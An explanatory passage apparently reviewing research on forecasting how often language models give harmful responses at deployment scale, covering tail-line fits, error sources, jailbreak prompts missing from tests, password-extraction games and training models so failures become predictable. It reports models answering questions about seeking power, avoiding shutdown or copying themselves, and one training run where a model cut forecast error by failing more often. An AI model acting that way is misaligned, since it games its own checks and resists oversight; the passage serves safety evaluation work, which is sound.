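The argument for a Gumbel tail in ψ is partly an analogy. The logarithm of a language model's average log-loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. Jones and colleagues compare drawing more prompts to training for longer, since both search for a higher probability of some text. By this analogy, the highest ψ would grow linearly with ln n, as it does for a Gumbel tail. They add that maxima of many other distributions also approach a Gumbel limit.

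### A worked example

Suppose a test has 999 prompts, and the ten highest elicitation probabilities are

1%, 0.6%, 0.35%, 0.28%, 0.2%, 0.15%, 0.13%, 0.1%, 0.09%, 0.08%

The scores ψ run from −1.53 for the first to −1.96 for the last, and their tail shares from 0.001 to 0.01. The least-squares line has a = −5.06 and b = −14.55. For a deployment of 100,000 prompts, ln n is 11.51, so

ψ(n) = −(11.51 − 14.55)/(−5.06) = −0.60

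and p(n) = exp(−e^0.60) ≈ 16%. The forecasts for other sizes are:

| Prompts in deployment | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.6% |
| 100,000 | 16% |
| 1 million | 31% |
| 1 billion | 74% |

The same line can be used to forecast how many prompts exceed a threshold. For an elicitation probability of 50%, which corresponds to ψ = 0.37, the forecast is about one prompt in 13 million.

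The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the most dangerous test prompt had an elicitation probability of 5% instead of 1%, and the other 998 prompts were unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 16% to 55%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Estimating an elicitation probability normally takes many responses per prompt. In most experiments, they instead used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, which they could calculate directly from the tested model's token probabilities.

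They split the prompts into small test sets and large deployment sets, then compared the forecasts with the deployment results. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores ψ instead of a line to the ten highest. The average errors below are in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of 10.

| Quantity forecast | Test prompts | Deployment prompts | Line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
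| Highest elicitation probability | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 | — | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Probability of at least one harmful response | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

In the main experiment, which covered two Claude models and their base versions, 72% of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of 10 of the truth. The 86% success rate, which Jones and colleagues also give in their summary for Anthropic, comes from a different setting, in which they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must be off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. However, the absolute difference between forecast and truth averaged less than 0.02 because the probabilities were so small.

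The line's predictions were too low in 34% of cases and the baseline's in 72%. Such underestimates give false reassurance. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the line's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the baseline's by only 0.08.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to measuring harm, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 0.17 on average, and were correct in 75% of cases about whether it would exceed 0.5. Sampling noise in the estimated probabilities tends to inflate the highest ones.

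In another experiment, the inputs were 100,000 system prompts for ordinary uses such as sales or medicine, and the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the test has a probability above 0.5, but the improvement over the baseline was smaller in those cases, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

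Finally, they used the forecasts to decide which of two models should generate attack prompts on a fixed budget. They picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings. Always picking the model that was better more often would have been right in 54%. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, they picked the better one 79% of the time.

Each of these deployments was at most about a thousand times as large as its test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they did not test this. Their forecasts also have no confidence intervals.

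### Noise in the highest scores

Schwarzer and Niekum analyse where the errors come from. When a test of M prompts forecasts the highest score among N deployment prompts,

forecast − highest deployment score ≈ rank noise + curvature − missing kind

so a positive total means that the forecast is too high. Rank noise arises because the tester does not know how rare the highest test scores really are. On average, a share i/(M + 1) of all prompts lies above the i-th highest score, which is why step 3 uses that value. But the line uses the logarithm of this share, and the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. The highest scores are therefore rarer on average than the line assumes, especially the very highest, and this makes the forecast rise too fast.

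One unit here is the increase in the score when prompts become e ≈ 2.7 times rarer. On an exactly straight tail, a line through ten scores is too high by an average of 0.8 units when the deployment is 10 times as large as the test, 1.5 units at 100 times and 2.3 units at 1,000 times. Jones and colleagues also remark that their forecasts tend to be slightly too high, and more so when they extrapolate further.

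Reading the line at a somewhat smaller deployment size is a simple correction that removes the average error. In the worked example, it lowers the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 16% to about 10%. The random error remains, and it is larger than the average error. For a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, the typical error is 3.2 units, while the average error is 1.0. In the worked example, a unit is about 0.2 on the ψ scale, so an error of three units would change a forecast of 16% to 4% or 36%.

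Using more than ten scores reduces the noise, but the line then covers a wider range of the tail, which increases the error if the tail is not straight.

### Curvature of the tail

The sign of the curvature error depends on how the tail compares with an exponential one. The following table shows the result of extending a line through the true 1% and 0.1% quantiles to a tail fraction of 0.001%. Because the line uses the true quantiles, there is no noise.

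| Distribution of scores | 1% quantile | 0.1% quantile | Line at 0.001% | True 0.001% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.017 | 1.000 |
| Normal | 2.33 | 3.09 | 4.62 | 4.26 |
| Exponential | 4.61 | 6.91 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Lognormal | 10.2 | 22.0 | 45.5 | 71.2 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 10 | 31.6 | 74.9 | 316 |

The forecast is too high for tails lighter than exponential and too low for heavier ones. The normal distribution has a lighter tail and the lognormal a heavier one, yet both have a Gumbel limit, so that limit alone does not make the straight-line forecast accurate over a hundredfold extrapolation. As the test grows, the curvature error becomes small relative to the rank noise for these two distributions, but not for Pareto or uniform scores.

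Schwarzer and Niekum measured the total error on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used five scores, including the length and toxicity of the answers, and forecast from 5,000 prompts to 50,000. The forecasts were too high on average for four of the five scores. They suspect that some scores approach an upper limit, so the tail flattens beyond the test while the line keeps rising, but their further checks did not confirm this.

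### A kind of prompt that the test lacks

The forecast is too low when the deployment contains a dangerous kind of prompt that the test lacks. Suppose that in the worked example one prompt in 10,000 contains a jailbreak with an elicitation probability of 90%. A test of 999 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, and the forecast from the line would then still be 16%, even though 100,000 deployment prompts would contain about ten jailbreaks.

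Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution instead of a line could correct for curvature, but not for a rare kind of prompt, because the common prompts follow their own tail, which may contain no information about the rare kind.

A change in the prompts after the test has a similar effect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the distributions of test and deployment scores can be almost identical by common measures, including the Wasserstein distance, and still differ by any amount at the one-in-n quantile if n is large enough, so the tester needs an assumption about the tail itself. If every high score is at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test population, the tester can allow for the change by forecasting for ρn prompts instead of n.

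Forecasts from real prompts can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 WildChat prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. They used 44 prompts at a time to forecast the highest probability at various deployment sizes, 200 times each, for eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some of these sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. These factors do not compare the models at a common deployment size, and they showed no consistent trend as models got larger.

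Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found underestimates in only a third of cases. One likely reason is that they used a single instruction to generate all their prompts for a given substance, whereas real users write many kinds of prompts. Their tests were also larger.

### Training a model to fail predictably

No forecast can predict a kind of failure that never appears in the test, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. In each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

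A model could also make its forecast accurate by failing more often. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a prompt's risk score. A penalty also discourages changes to the model's other behaviour.

They tested this on a game in which the model has to keep a password secret while users try to extract it. A test of 44 prompts usually lacked the most dangerous kind of attack, which the 891 deployment prompts usually contained. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to keep the password secret reduced it by a factor of less than 6, as did correcting the original model's forecasts afterwards. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability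 of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude.

In a second setting, an agent had to cross a grid with occasional traps. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for higher reward reduced it by a factor of 15. Adding a correction fitted to earlier forecasts raised these factors to 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

Lower and more closely bunched scores make a forecast easier even if the tail is no straighter. In later runs of the password game, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. After Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the trained model's scores to undo the bunching, its squared error was about five times that of the original model. They treat this result as a diagnostic because other ways of rescaling would give different values.

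They also developed a version that changes the model as little as possible. This version cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, so the typical error fell by about half. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat prompts, and in a small check the models still answered nearly all ordinary prompts normally. Earlier attempts on WildChat had failed because the trained models produced mostly asterisks.

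The method has been shown to work only for models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the language-model scores covered only a single token. A model could learn to lower a single-token score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several models with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained models leaked it in none.

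A more basic limit is that the training prompts included the rare attacks. The new passwords were tested with the same kinds of attack, so the results don't show that the method would make an unknown kind of failure predictable. Training also requires scoring as many prompts as the simulated deployment contains, so the method is worthwhile mainly when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests.

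### Forecasting without a tail model

Angell and colleagues forecast the worst elicitation probability without a line or a limit theorem. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then for n independent prompts

P(at least one prompt above τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

They replace F with the observed shares in a test set. To try this, they reused their estimates for the 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, 25 for each of 309 requests. They put a random 30% of these prompts in the test set and the rest in the deployment set. They report that the forecasts matched the deployment results well at several thresholds.

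The formula cannot predict elicitation probabilities above the highest one in the test. If τ is higher than that, the observed F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is 0, even for a billion new prompts. If τ is just below it, the forecast depends on very few test prompts. If one of about 2,318 test prompts exceeds τ, the forecast probability that at least one of 5,400 new prompts will exceed it is 90%. But the exact interval for a single event allows a true probability from 6% to nearly 100%, even if the prompts are independent.

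The paraphrases also make the task easier than forecasting for new requests. A random split puts an average of 7.5 paraphrases of each request in the test set and 17.5 in the deployment set. The chance that the test set contains no version of a given request is 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500. The experiment therefore shows that the forecast works for new wordings of requests already in the test. Other forecasts are too low because some kinds of prompt are missing from the test set, which almost never happens with this split.

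Paraphrases of one request also tend to have related elicitation probabilities, so F is based on fewer than 2,318 independent observations. If deployment prompts also come in families, the exponent n overstates the number of independent chances to exceed τ. Suppose 0.1% of prompts exceed τ, and either all 25 paraphrases of a request exceed it or none do. Among 5,000 prompts from 200 requests, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is 18%, while the formula gives 99%.

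Splitting the data by request would be a harder test. About 93 requests, with all their paraphrases, would go into the test set and 216 into the deployment set, so a request with unusually dangerous wordings would have a 70% chance of being absent from the test set.
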